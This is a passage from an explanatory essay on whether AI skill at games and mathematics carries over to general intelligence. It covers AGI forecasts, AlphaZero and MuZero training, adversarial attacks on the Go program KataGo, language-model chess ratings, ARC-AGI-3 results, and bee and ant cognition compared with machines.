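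The better reason to take the proof more seriously than Deep Blue's victory is that Claude is a general-purpose model. Alpöge used an internal version, which may have had more mathematical training than the public one, but Claude was not built only to prove theorems. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that such ability doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, so that a model could prove the Riemann hypothesis and still struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky expects the methods to work for anything that can be tested definitively, including making AI better at building AI.

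These views are compatible. Mathematics written in Lean has exact rules and an indisputable result, two of the features that attracted Shannon to chess. Extrapolating from the Riemann proof to other work that a computer can check is reasonable, and that includes much programming and some AI research. The case for extrapolating to weddings is weaker because a computer can't check the result in the same way.

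### Whether Legg's forecast came true

At the time of Legg's deadline, people disagreed about whether machines had met it. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises an early 2026 *Nature* commentary in which Chen and colleagues argued that they had. They use a common definition of artificial general intelligence as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They think we should judge machines' intelligence as we judge other people's, by what they say and do, without examining their inner workings. In their view, language models have already given more evidence of intelligence than we ask of any person.

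They also answer several objections. One is that models need far more data than children, to which they reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one year. Chollet would disagree, since he equates intelligence with the speed of learning. Another objection is that models have no bodies, to which they reply that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. One commenter, Will Conner, pointed out that Hawking still had a body and goals of his own.

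The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected to judging intelligence by behaviour at all. A large enough table listing a good answer to every possible question would behave intelligently, but the intelligence would belong to whoever filled it in. This is a sound objection to defining intelligence by behaviour. It is a weaker reason to doubt that a particular machine is intelligent, because nobody could put a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a table until someone had found one.

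Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Nature* and published a longer version online. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they accuse Chen and colleagues of lowering the standard for AGI. They argue that the term originally meant flexible, reliable competence in unfamiliar conditions, which high scores on well-known tests don't establish. They cite an experiment in which models and people judged the reliability of news sources. The final verdicts often agreed, but when the evidence was mixed, people tended to withhold judgment while the models answered confidently.

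That experiment is good evidence of a difference in judgement, at least in the models it tested. Their economic evidence is weaker. It includes studies from 2023 of how many workplace tasks AI could do, but these are about much older systems. It also includes an economist's estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, which is itself a forecast.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues base their standard partly on the definition that Legg wrote with Hutter. Legg's forecast therefore succeeds by Chen and colleagues' standard but fails by their critics' reading of Legg's own. Either way, it was far closer than Simon's, because nobody could seriously have had this argument in 1980.

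### What experts expect now

Mitchell cites surveys of AI researchers from 2016 and 2018 in which the median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI fell between 2040 and 2060. In 2025, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) reported that 76% of 475 people surveyed thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence.

The question behind that figure was about a method, though people often cite the figure as a forecast that general intelligence is far away. Someone could expect a new method next year and still be among the 76%. It is also unclear what counts as a current approach. Alexander and his critic disagreed about whether models that work longer on each problem should count. The respondents also answered before the results of 2026, which have changed at least one well-informed person's mind.

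Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away or more. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published that November, he wrote that he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Progress in mathematics was a major reason. Simon made the same kind of inference, from striking results in a few fields to success in all of them within a few years. Patel has much better evidence, because the results are at the top of the human range and come largely from systems that already do many other things.

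The researcher Ege Erdil is less convinced. In a debate that Patel published two weeks later, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, and his median date for full automation was 2040. The two men's forecasts differ partly because they were answering different questions. A machine could match every expert at desk work long before machines could do all the physical work. Fisher and Severini argue that such disputes depend less on technical facts than on people's assumptions about how technology changes. They quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who attributed his own pessimism to being "mildly depressed".

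Patel's forecast will be easier to score than a forecast of a 20% chance, which a single outcome can't refute. He will have been wrong if AI can't match the best experts in some field at the end of 2030.

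## Experiments on whether game-playing skill carries over to other tasks

Patel's forecast depends on AI's success in mathematics spreading to other fields. Games are a good way to test this kind of assumption, because researchers can measure how well a program plays one game, give it a different one and see how much of its skill carries over.

### How AlphaZero learns a game

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, combines a neural network with a tree search and uses each to improve the other. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that takes a position and produces two outputs, a policy and a value. The policy gives each legal move a probability of being the one to play. The value predicts the result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, with 0 for a draw. It does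 the same job as Shannon's evaluation function, but the network isn't given the values of the pieces.

Before each move, the program uses a method called Monte Carlo tree search to run hundreds of simulations. Each simulation follows one line of play from the current position. At every step, the program favours moves that have a high policy probability, that led to good positions in earlier simulations, or that it has rarely tried. When the line reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the program uses that estimate to update the running average for each move along the way. The more simulations include a move, the higher the search ranks it.

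The training games come from self-play, in which the program plays both sides. Suppose the policy gives a knight move a probability of 30%, but the search keeps finding good positions after it and spends 640 of its 800 simulations there. The search then gives the move a probability of 80%, so training pushes the policy from 30% towards 80%. Suppose also that the network predicted a value of 0.2 and the player went on to win, which counts as 1. The prediction was 0.8 too low, so training raises the predicted value of similar positions.

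Gradient descent makes both corrections at once by reducing a single measure of error:

error = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game and v is the value the network predicted, so the example contributes 0.8², or 0.64. The middle part is smallest when the policy, p, matches the search's recommendations, π. The last part discourages extreme parameters, where θ stands for the network's parameters and c is a small constant.

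The search usually plays better than the network could alone, so the network learns from a slightly stronger player. As the network improves, the search that relies on it improves too. AlphaZero started with random moves and, using thousands of specialised chips, overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training. In a match of 100 games, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. Shannon's preference for a selective search therefore looks reasonable in hindsight, although the search needed a trained network to become this strong.

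Silver and colleagues used the same network layout and almost the same settings for AlphaZero in chess, shogi and Go. In shogi, AlphaZero beat a champion program by 90 games to 8, with two draws. This supports the inference about methods, because one procedure mastered three games without anyone programming in expert knowledge of each. But the games are quite similar. All three have two players, exact rules and no hidden information. AlphaZero's makers also gave it the rules.

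There is much less support for inferring other abilities from one ability. Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, starting from random parameters every time, so nothing it learned in one game carried over to the next. A person who plays chess, by contrast, already knows what it means to threaten a piece or set a trap when taking up shogi. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, points out that a network trained for chess or shogi can't play Go well.

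### MuZero and games without a rulebook

AlphaZero needs the rules of the game to look ahead, because its search has to compute which position follows each move. It therefore can't be used on most practical problems, where nobody can write down exactly what will happen next. DeepMind's next system, MuZero, learns to predict the consequences of its actions from experience.

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three functions:

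- The representation function turns what the program observes, such as a board or a video-game screen, into a set of numbers called the hidden state.
- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward.
- The prediction function gives a policy and a value for each hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does for each real position.

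The tree search can then look ahead through hidden states instead of real positions. In training, MuZero takes a moment from a past game, predicts five steps ahead using the actions that followed, and compares its predictions with the rewards, results and search recommendations from that game. A hidden state only has to contain whatever helps the program predict those three things, so it need not resemble a chessboard.

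MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues also tried it on 57 Atari video games, where it beat the previous best system in 42. These games have no opponent in the usual sense, and many of them reward quick reactions more than deep planning, so they test whether the method works beyond board games. Alexander's list of steps by which learning algorithms would become more general also included the move from board games to video games.

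However, search, the part of the method that most resembled Deep Blue, was the least useful part on the new games. MuZero kept getting stronger at Go with more time to search, but at the Atari games it improved only slightly, stopped improving at about 100 simulations, and already played well with just one. Search did help during training, at least in *Ms. Pac-Man*, the game used to test this.

MuZero also had to learn every game separately. A version that needed less data still used 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of continuous play at 60 frames a second. It reached a median of 731% of the human testers' score, but the testers learned faster, so they rank higher if intelligence is equated with the speed of learning, as Chollet does.

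### Weak players that beat superhuman Go programs

Even within one game, skill doesn't always carry over to unusual positions. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. KataGo learns by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero.

The attacker played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It had no access to KataGo's parameters, and during games it could only place stones or pass.

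The first attack exploited passing. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the scoring rules KataGo used, an area doesn't count as a player's territory if enemy stones remain in it. The attacker left a few hopeless stones in KataGo's area, KataGo passed without removing them, and the attacker passed too and won on points. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. Training the attacker took only 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

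Wang and colleagues then blocked the trick with a hand-written rule about when KataGo could pass, and trained a new attacker, which found a more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The new attacker got KataGo to surround a small group of the attacker's stones with a ring of its own, then surrounded that ring. KataGo did not detect the threat until it was too late to save the ring. The attacker won over 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72% even when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move.

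The attacker loses to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Human experts have also learned the ring trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without help from a computer.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences by training new attackers against each one. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had already added positions with rings to its training. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other. For the third, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently, in case the original type caused the vulnerability.

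| Defence | Positions the defender examined per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Added ring positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Added ring positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, fresh attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, fresh attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
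| Nine rounds of attack and defence, last-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% came from a new attack in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and the rules then barred it from recapturing. All the other attackers in the table used some version of the ring.

The defences helped. KataGo could learn to beat any particular attacker with fairly little compute, and the nine rounds made it much harder for a fresh attacker to win when KataGo searched deeply. But each time, KataGo seems to have learned about the particular rings it had seen rather than rings in general. A person would find the variations barely different and no harder to handle.

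The attacker's advantages don't fully explain why KataGo can't cope with these positions, since amateurs can without any special preparation. But the contest doesn't show that people have no such weaknesses. The attacker practised against a frozen copy of KataGo, which no opponent of a human champion can do, and a person who fell for the ring once would probably be more careful the next time.

These results make inferring other abilities from one ability seem even less reliable. KataGo's victories over strong players suggested that it could identify which groups of stones were safe, one of the most basic ideas in Go. But it could do this only for the kinds of groups that come up when good players play each other.

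### Can general systems play chess?

Unlike Deep Blue, language models can do many kinds of tasks, so researchers can use them to test the inference about abilities in reverse, by checking whether general ability brings skill at chess.

In early experiments, skill did not carry over. Saplin had early language models play 30 games each against a program that picked legal moves at random. The models could ask for a list of legal moves, but none won a game. Many games reached the 200-move limit.

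In August 2025, Google's Kaggle platform held a three-day knockout chess tournament for eight language models. According to Chessdom, models in Kaggle's main ranking received only text and had no tools. The Federal's *OpenAI vs Grok vs Gemini in world's first AI chess tournament* reports that OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 in the final. Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, who commented on the games, estimated o3's strength at about 1200 and Grok's at about 800.

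Those numbers are Elo ratings, so they imply an expected score for the match. A win counts as one point and a draw as half. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, A's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

With ratings of 1200 and 800, the exponent is −400/400, or −1, so E = 1/(1 + 0.1), which is about 0.91. Over four games, o3 should have scored about 3.6 points. It won all four, so Carlsen's guesses were reasonable. The expected score depends only on the rating gap, so it would be the same for a player rated 2800 against one rated 2400. The formula also assumes that strength is a single number, so it would give KataGo's attacker almost no chance.

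TechRadar's *OpenAI o3 checkmates Grok in a chess showdown* quotes Carlsen comparing Grok to a club player who has learned opening theory and "literally knows nothing else". Bar-Hillel found much the same about Greenblatt's program in the 1960s.

*ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 language models in more than 800 games. None beat Maia-1100, an engine that imitates amateur players and is rated about 1600 on the website Lichess. Some lost to an opponent that moved at random, usually because they failed to produce a legal move, even though most had a list of legal moves to choose from. *LLM Chess* (2025) also found that many leading models struggled to finish games or to beat weak opponents consistently.

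Newer models have overtaken Maia-1100. In November 2026, chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* gave these figures. The words in brackets are settings for how long a model works on each move.

| Player | Released | Rating | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | November 2026 | 2243 | 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | September 2026 | 1996 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (high) | November 2025 | 1963 | 51 |
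| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | November 2026 | 1867 | 11 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | September 2023 | 1643 | 118 |
| Maia-1100 | | 1628 | 537 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (medium) | November 2025 | 623 | 34 |
| GPT-5.5 (extra high) | April 2026 | 501 | 55 |
| Random mover | | 400 | 2,003 |

The best general models now play chess like strong club players. Gemini 4 Carbon's rating corresponds to about 2130 on the scale used in official tournaments, where the grandmaster title requires 2500. Its true rating could easily be 200 points higher or lower, since it has played only 13 games. The list had no rating yet for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest model.

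chessbenchllm lets a model try again after one illegal move, but a second one in the same game loses. Claude Fable 5.2's moves were legal at the first attempt 98.2% of the time. That sounds high, but if the errors are spread evenly, about half of all 40-move games would contain at least one. Human beginners also make illegal moves, but it is strange to see them from a player who can beat most amateurs.

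The oddest entry is GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. It is more than two and a half years older than GPT-5.5 and much worse at almost everything else, yet its chess rating is over 1,100 points higher. GPT-5.5's broader ability clearly didn't carry over to chess. Liu and colleagues cite an analysis that attributed GPT-3.5's chess skill to patterns memorised from written game records.

Gemini 3 Pro's rating, however, rose by 1,340 points when the same network could work on each move for longer, so a low rating may reflect the setting as much as what the model has learned. Ratings also differ between tests, which makes comparisons safer within one list than between lists. GPT-5.6 Sol is rated 1587 on this list and 2071 in a Princeton experiment, while Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists a leaderboard that gave Gemini 3.1 Pro 1869, about 300 points less than chessbenchllm does.

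There is some evidence that abilities go together in these models, as they do in people. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reports that in early 2026 Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led Kaggle's rankings in both chess and Werewolf, a party game in which players must work out who is lying. Werewolf is much closer to charades than to chess, so this is some evidence against Marcus's view that such games are a far harder test for machines. But two closely related models from one company are a very small sample, and nothing suggests that their skill at chess caused their skill at spotting liars.

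### Borrowing a chess engine's skill

A general system can also get good at chess by using a specialist program, and the simplest way to get one is to write it. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) measured the strength of chess engines that AI coding agents had written in many programming languages. The strongest, written in Java, was rated about 2096, and the typical engine was rated between 1400 and 1700. An agent can write such an engine without being good at chess itself, just as Greenblatt didn't need to be able to beat his own program.

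*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes Queen, a Princeton model released in October 2026. Queen joins the network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, to SmolLM3-3B, a small language model with hardly any chess training. New connecting layers let the language model draw on Leela's internal representation of the board as it writes.

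Bhaskar and colleagues first trained the connecting layers with questions about positions. The easiest were about which pieces stood where, and the hardest were about which pieces could capture which others after a series of moves. They then trained the model on GPT-5.6 Sol's explanations of moves. After that, they repeated a cycle seven times. In each cycle, the model generated three moves and explained the position that would follow each one, and a second language model merged the three explanations into one explanation of the original position. The researchers then discarded results with bad moves and trained the model on the rest.

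In AlphaZero's training loop, looking ahead gives a better answer than the model could produce immediately, and the model then learns to produce that answer without looking ahead.

Queen's rating rose from 1782 to 2697 over the seven cycles, close to the 2730 of a typical grandmaster playing fast games on Lichess. In the same test, Gemini 3.1 Pro rated 2201 and GPT-5.6 Sol 2071. The test was only 32 games, all against chess engines, so Queen's exact rating is uncertain, but its lead over the other two models is too large to be due to chance.

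Most of the chess knowledge came from Leela. When Bhaskar and colleagues removed it and gave the language model a written list of the pieces instead, the model lost all 32 games, which works out to a rating of 514. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) concludes that removing the engine lowers Queen's rating by 2,183 points. That is a mistake, because the version without Leela never went through the seven cycles. The fair comparison is with the full model's rating at the same stage, which was 1782, or 1,268 points higher. Even this difference is only a rough guide, since a player who loses every game could be almost any strength below the weakest opponent.

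The model that kept Leela but skipped the questions about positions also lost every game, so the language model had to learn how to use Leela's expert knowledge. This fits Tooby's view that getting specialists to work together is a problem in its own right, and it shows that training can solve that problem for at least one specialist.

Novaknown is right that Leela's network plays better without the language model, with a rating of 2987. But Queen doesn't simply repeat Leela's choices. In 1,000 positions with at least five good moves, it picked a different move 538 times. Its explanations are less impressive than its play. GPT-5.6 Sol gave them 2.76 out of 5 for their use of chess ideas and gave its own explanations 3.61. Sol is not an ideal judge because it was also scoring itself, but Bhaskar and colleagues accept that Queen sometimes invents ideas that don't apply to the position.

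Queen doesn't show that skill with language leads to skill at chess, or the reverse. It is relevant to the inference about methods, because Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that the same method could connect language models to expert networks for robotics or for operating a computer. That is plausible, but they tested it only on chess, where they already had an excellent expert network and could use Stockfish to catch bad moves.

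### Learning an unfamiliar game

Chess is a poor test of whether language models can handle new things, because their training data includes an enormous amount about it. ARC-AGI-3 avoids this problem by using unfamiliar game-like environments. The system gets no instructions, so it has to find out what its actions do and what counts as winning. When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve all the environments, while the best models scored under 1%.

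By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the test's standard setup. thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, relays organiser-verified scores for GPT-6.2 Astra of 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models.

A setup is the software around a model that controls what information the model receives after each action, what it can write down and how much of the past it can access. OpenAI had already announced a score of 98.6% for the earlier GPT-6 Astra in September, and Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* relayed a warning that such scores depend on details like whether a system has persistent memory.

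The gap of almost 30 points for the same model has two possible explanations. The standard setup may have held Astra back, as a chess player would suffer if they had to forget the game after every few moves. A persistent memory would help with nearly any long task, so in that case 100% is the better measure of what the model can do. Alternatively, people may have built knowledge of the test into the software, in which case they deserve part of the credit and the extra points won't carry over to other tasks. The software was adapted to OpenAI's models, not to particular puzzles, which makes the first explanation more likely. Testing the system on a different kind of unfamiliar task, with the same setup, would show which explanation is right.

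The ranking also depends on the setup. Fable 5.2 is ahead when both models use the standard setup. Astra's perfect score would put it ahead, but that score came from a different setup, so the standard scores are the right ones for comparing the two models.

Of these experiments, ARC-AGI-3 best supports the inference about abilities. AlphaZero needed a new network for each game and MuZero needed weeks' worth of play, but here a single general-purpose model learns a new environment as it plays, without changing its parameters. However, developers have known since March what kind of test to expect, and they could have trained their models on thousands of similar games. If they did, the environments were more familiar to the models than they look, and a high score is weaker evidence of how the models would cope with tasks other than small on-screen games.

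General models went from almost nothing to a high score on ARC-AGI-3 in eight months, while chess programs took fifty years to cross the human range. The near-zero score in March was therefore very weak evidence that success was a long way off.

GPT-6 Astra did almost perfectly on unfamiliar games, at least on OpenAI's setup, but its chess was still far below a grandmaster's. These results are compatible because learning a simple game quickly and playing a deep one extremely well are different skills. Most people mean the first when they talk about general intelligence.

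### Does training on games improve anything else?

Researchers can study whether skill at a game carries over to other subjects by testing one model on those subjects before and after training it on the game. This is better than comparing finished models, which differ in so many ways that the comparison can't show that one skill produced another.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small model that had finished close to the bottom of their chess ranking, on conversations about chess and then on reasoning from games that other language models had played in ChessArena. In the last stage, the model practised choosing moves and was rewarded according to Stockfish's assessment of each one. Afterwards, when given a list of legal moves, it was the best of the models that answer without reasoning at length.

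The model also got better at identifying pieces and their legal moves, which Liu and colleagues hadn't trained it to do. This is transfer, but only to a closely related skill, since anyone who gets better at chess will probably also get better at seeing which moves are possible.

More interestingly, the model also improved at programming, mathematics and logical reasoning. Liu and colleagues cautiously suggest that the strategic reasoning it learned from chess may carry over to other subjects. If so, this is the kind of transfer people hoped for in the 1950s but AlphaZero never showed.

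The improvement in mathematics might instead come from imitating stronger language models, whose reasoning about chess made up much of the training material. A weak model that imitates stronger ones may pick up general habits, such as working through the options one by one and checking an answer before giving it, which would help with mathematics whatever the subject of the examples. One could test this by training another copy of Qwen3-8B on the same amount of equally good reasoning about a different subject, such as cookery. If that copy improved just as much at mathematics, the gain could not be attributed to chess in particular. It would also help to test a copy that had only the last stage of training, in which the model learns from the results of its own moves rather than by imitation.

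The same problem affects the argument from mathematics to everything else. We can't tell from Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis whether training on mathematics makes a model better at biology, because Claude's makers trained it on both. The right experiment would compare two copies of one model with equal amounts of training, only one of which had concentrated on mathematics. If the mathematical copy also did better at designing experiments, Patel would have good reason to expect progress to spread by itself. If it didn't, AI could still master other fields, but developers would have to find suitable training for each one.

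## Insects and machines compared

People who doubt that AI is close to general intelligence often say that it can't yet match even simple animals. Shevlin, Vold and colleagues made this case in 2019 in *The limits of machine intelligence*, citing the social learning of bees as one example of animal intelligence well ahead of AI. In their view, no AI system came close to living things at transferring information between tasks, retaining it for long periods or correcting its own errors.

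Insects are a good test of this claim because biologists have studied their abilities closely and mapped every neuron in one insect's brain. AI has changed a great deal since 2019, so the comparison should use newer machines.

### How an insect finds its way home

Desert ants can return accurately to their nest after travelling hundreds of metres, according to *I2Bot*, a paper on software for simulating insect navigation. They do this by path integration, keeping a running total of how far they have gone in each direction.

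Suppose an ant walks 30 m east from its nest and then 40 m north. The nest is now 30 m to the west and 40 m to the south, so the straight-line distance home is √(30² + 40²), or 50 m, and the direction is 37° west of due south. If the ant then walks 10 m west, the nest is 20 m to the west and still 40 m to the south, and the distance falls to about 45 m. The ant doesn't have to remember its route, because the running total is enough to find the way home.

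Bees and ants can find their way home by keeping track of the direction and distance they have travelled. They get their direction from the sky, including its pattern of polarised light. Bees judge distance by how fast the ground moves through their field of view, while ants seem to count steps. In a 2006 experiment, Matthias Wittlinger and colleagues let desert ants walk ten metres to a feeder and then glued stilts to their legs. On the way back, the ants walked about 15 metres before they started looking for the nest.

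*An anatomically constrained model for path integration in the bee brain* (Stone, Webb and colleagues, 2017) proposed a neural circuit that could do the adding up. According to *Reinforcement learning as a robotics-inspired framework for insect navigation*, one set of neurons in each half of the brain represents the bee's heading along eight directions, 45° apart. A second set accumulates the bee's speed, adjusted for its heading.

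A simplified version has eight counters, one for each direction. Each counter adds the distance travelled multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the direction of travel and its own direction. For the ant's outward journey, the counters would read:

| Counter | After 30 m east | Added by 40 m north | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| North-east | 21.2 | 28.3 | 49.5 |
| East | 30 | 0 | 30 |
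| South-east | 21.2 | −28.3 | −7.1 |
| South | 0 | −40 | −40 |
| South-west | −21.2 | −28.3 | −49.5 |
| West | −30 | 0 | −30 |
| North-west | −21.2 | 28.3 | 7.1 |

The totals form a wave around the compass that would peak at 50, in a direction between north and north-east. This is exactly where the ant is relative to the nest, so home is in the opposite direction. Neurons can't fire a negative number of times, so a real circuit would have to represent negative totals as activity below some resting level. In the model of Stone and colleagues, other neurons then steer the bee by comparing its current heading with the one it needs.

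Biologists haven't settled whether real brains store the total this way. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs*, a study of the fruit fly's navigation centre, found wiring that could in principle do arithmetic with directions and distances. But it cites about twenty models of path integration, which disagree on points such as whether the brain stores the route home as one quantity or as separate components. *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee* describes an earlier model that added neurons to the bee circuit to store the positions of several places, so that a bee could work out a route between two of them. Bumblebees have 15 to 20 neurons of the right shape in each half of the brain, which would limit how many places they could store.

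Errors in path integration accumulate. A 5° compass error puts an insect almost 9 m off course after 100 m. Insects therefore also remember what the surroundings of the nest look like, and honeybees make short learning flights around the hive before longer trips.

### A drone that navigates like a bee

In *Efficient robot navigation inspired by honeybee learning flights*, Ou, Hagenaars and colleagues (2026) copied this combination in a small drone that flies without GPS. The drone first flies loops close to home, taking panoramic photographs. For each photograph, path integration estimates the direction and distance home, and a neural network learns to make the same estimate from the picture alone. The drone can then fly far away and return by path integration. When it reaches where home should be, it switches to the network, which corrects the accumulated error.

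The networks take up only 3.4 kilobytes (868 parameters) and 42.3 kilobytes, whereas a robot that navigates with a detailed map typically needs hundreds of megabytes. The drone also needs few examples. It stops to take 36 photographs on a typical learning flight, but the training software turns these into almost 13,000 by rotating each one in steps of one degree.

After outward flights of 30 to 110 m, the drone came within half a metre of home all 17 times. On flights of 200 to 600 m over a large open field, it succeeded on four of five flights in light wind and two of four in strong wind. Wind tilted the camera, and sun glare spoiled some pictures. Ou and colleagues also had to put objects on the ground because the field had no landmarks nearby. Nine flights are too few to give a reliable success rate, but they show that the method can work over hundreds of metres.

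The drone lags behind the bee for reasons other than path integration. Ou and colleagues simulated how large an area around home a navigator would have to learn to be nearly sure of ending up inside it. The area was 3.8% of the total flight area for the drone, 3.4% for an insect with roughly a honeybee's accuracy, and 0.24% with a method that uses a magnetic compass.

Bees are better at nearly everything else. They forage up to several kilometres from the hive, and insects that miss their nest search for it systematically, which the drone can't yet do. The drone can also return to only one home. The ideas weren't entirely new, and in the journal's *Peer Review File* a referee judged the algorithm "interesting but not strikingly original". The achievement was to get the whole method working outdoors on a small computer.

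### What bees can learn

A honeybee can learn to associate a colour or smell with sugar in about three trials. Giurfa, Zhang and Jenett (2001), in *The concepts of ‘sameness’ and ‘difference’ in an insect*, reported the more surprising result that bees could learn a rule about whether two things match. The researchers trained bees to fly into a Y-shaped maze with a sample, such as a blue disc, at the entrance. One arm had a matching disc and the other a yellow one, and the bee found sugar only if it chose the match. Other bees had to choose the disc that didn't match.

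The bees took about 60 trials to learn this and reached an average of around 75% correct, compared with 50% for guessing. When the experimenters replaced the colours with striped patterns the bees had never seen, the bees still chose correctly about as often, which a simple association between blue and sugar can't explain. Bees trained with smells could even apply the rule to colours.

Cope, Vasilaki and colleagues (2018), in *Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network*, showed that a simple circuit might be enough to learn to choose a matching or non-matching stimulus. Some neurons in a bee's brain respond up to 50% less strongly when the bee meets the same stimulus again within a few minutes. In the model, a second group of neurons fires only when the first group responds strongly, so it fires for new stimuli but not for repeated ones. The model learns to approach when the second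 group fires if sugar comes with the non-matching choice, and to hold back if sugar comes with the match. The signal doesn't depend on whether the stimulus is a colour or a smell, so the rule transfers between them without further learning. The model learned at about the same rate as real bees.

The biologist Giurfa (2021), in *Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees*, welcomes this model but still says bees have concepts of sameness and difference, because they pass the tests scientists use for other animals. That is reasonable if a concept is whatever lets an animal pass such tests. But if the model is right, the bee's concept of "same" may amount to "I met this a moment ago", which is much less than a person means by the word. Bees can also pick the odd one out of three discs shown together. This seems harder to explain by familiarity, although a bee that inspects the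 discs one at a time would meet the repeated colour twice.

Bees' movements can make other tasks easier too. *High-Speed Videography Reveals How Honeybees Can Turn a Spatial Concept Learning Task Into a Simple Discrimination Task* describes how bees do this by flying past the parts of a pattern in a fixed order. They may therefore not need a concept of "above" or "below" to solve a puzzle that seems to require one.

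Biologists have also argued about whether bees count. *Number-Based Visual Generalisation in the Honeybee* reports that bees trained to match displays by number could match three blue dots with three yellow lemons. According to *Numerical Cognition in Bees and Other Insects*, they were right about 80% of the time with new objects, but did no better than chance at matching four with four. *Non-numerical strategies used by bees to solve numerical cognition tasks* describes a different test, in which ten bees learned to choose displays with more shapes and ten learned to choose displays with fewer. Displays with more shapes also had a greater total edge length, and the bees relied on cues like this instead of number. That weakens the evidence from tasks of choosing more or fewer, but it doesn't explain the matching results, because some of those experiments controlled for edge length and area.

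Bees also have clear limits. *Honey bees rely on associative stimulus strength after training* found that they failed at transitive inference, which means concluding that A beats C from knowing that A beats B and B beats C. The bees relied on how strongly they associated each smell with a reward. Current language models can solve written puzzles like this, though they were trained on far more examples than a bee could encounter in its life.

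### Copying what no bee works out alone

Bumblebees can learn from each other. In *Bumblebees acquire alternative puzzle-box solutions via social learning*, Bridges, MaBouDi and colleagues (2023) trained a bee to open a box in one of two ways, and the same technique spread through its colony. Some bees without a demonstrator also opened the box, so the experiment didn't show that bees could copy a technique they couldn't have discovered themselves.

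In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) used a harder puzzle box. A bee had to push a blue tab out of the way, which earned it nothing, before it could push a red tab and reach the sugar. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for three hours a day, two for 12 days and the third for 24, but no bee opened a box. Even the demonstrators learned the blue step only because the researchers temporarily put sugar under the blue tab. But five of 15 untrained bees that foraged beside a demonstrator learned the whole sequence without ever getting a reward for the blue tab.

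Bridges and colleagues offer a fairly simple explanation. Some demonstrators pushed the tabs separately, while others squeezed between them in one continuous movement. All five successful learners had watched squeezers and tended to follow them closely, so they may have made the movement themselves and found sugar almost immediately. The evidence for this is suggestive but not strong, because even if the technique made no difference, there would still be about a 1 in 12 chance that all five learners came from the ten bees with squeezing demonstrators.

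Either way, the result is remarkable for an animal with so small a brain. Machines can learn much longer sequences than bees can, but they often need far more practice. A bee working alone seems unable to learn an unrewarded step that leads to a reward later, whereas AlphaZero learned only from the results of finished games, each with dozens of unrewarded moves. It needed millions of games to do so, while the successful bees needed 30 to 40 sessions with a demonstrator.

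### Brain size, operations and energy

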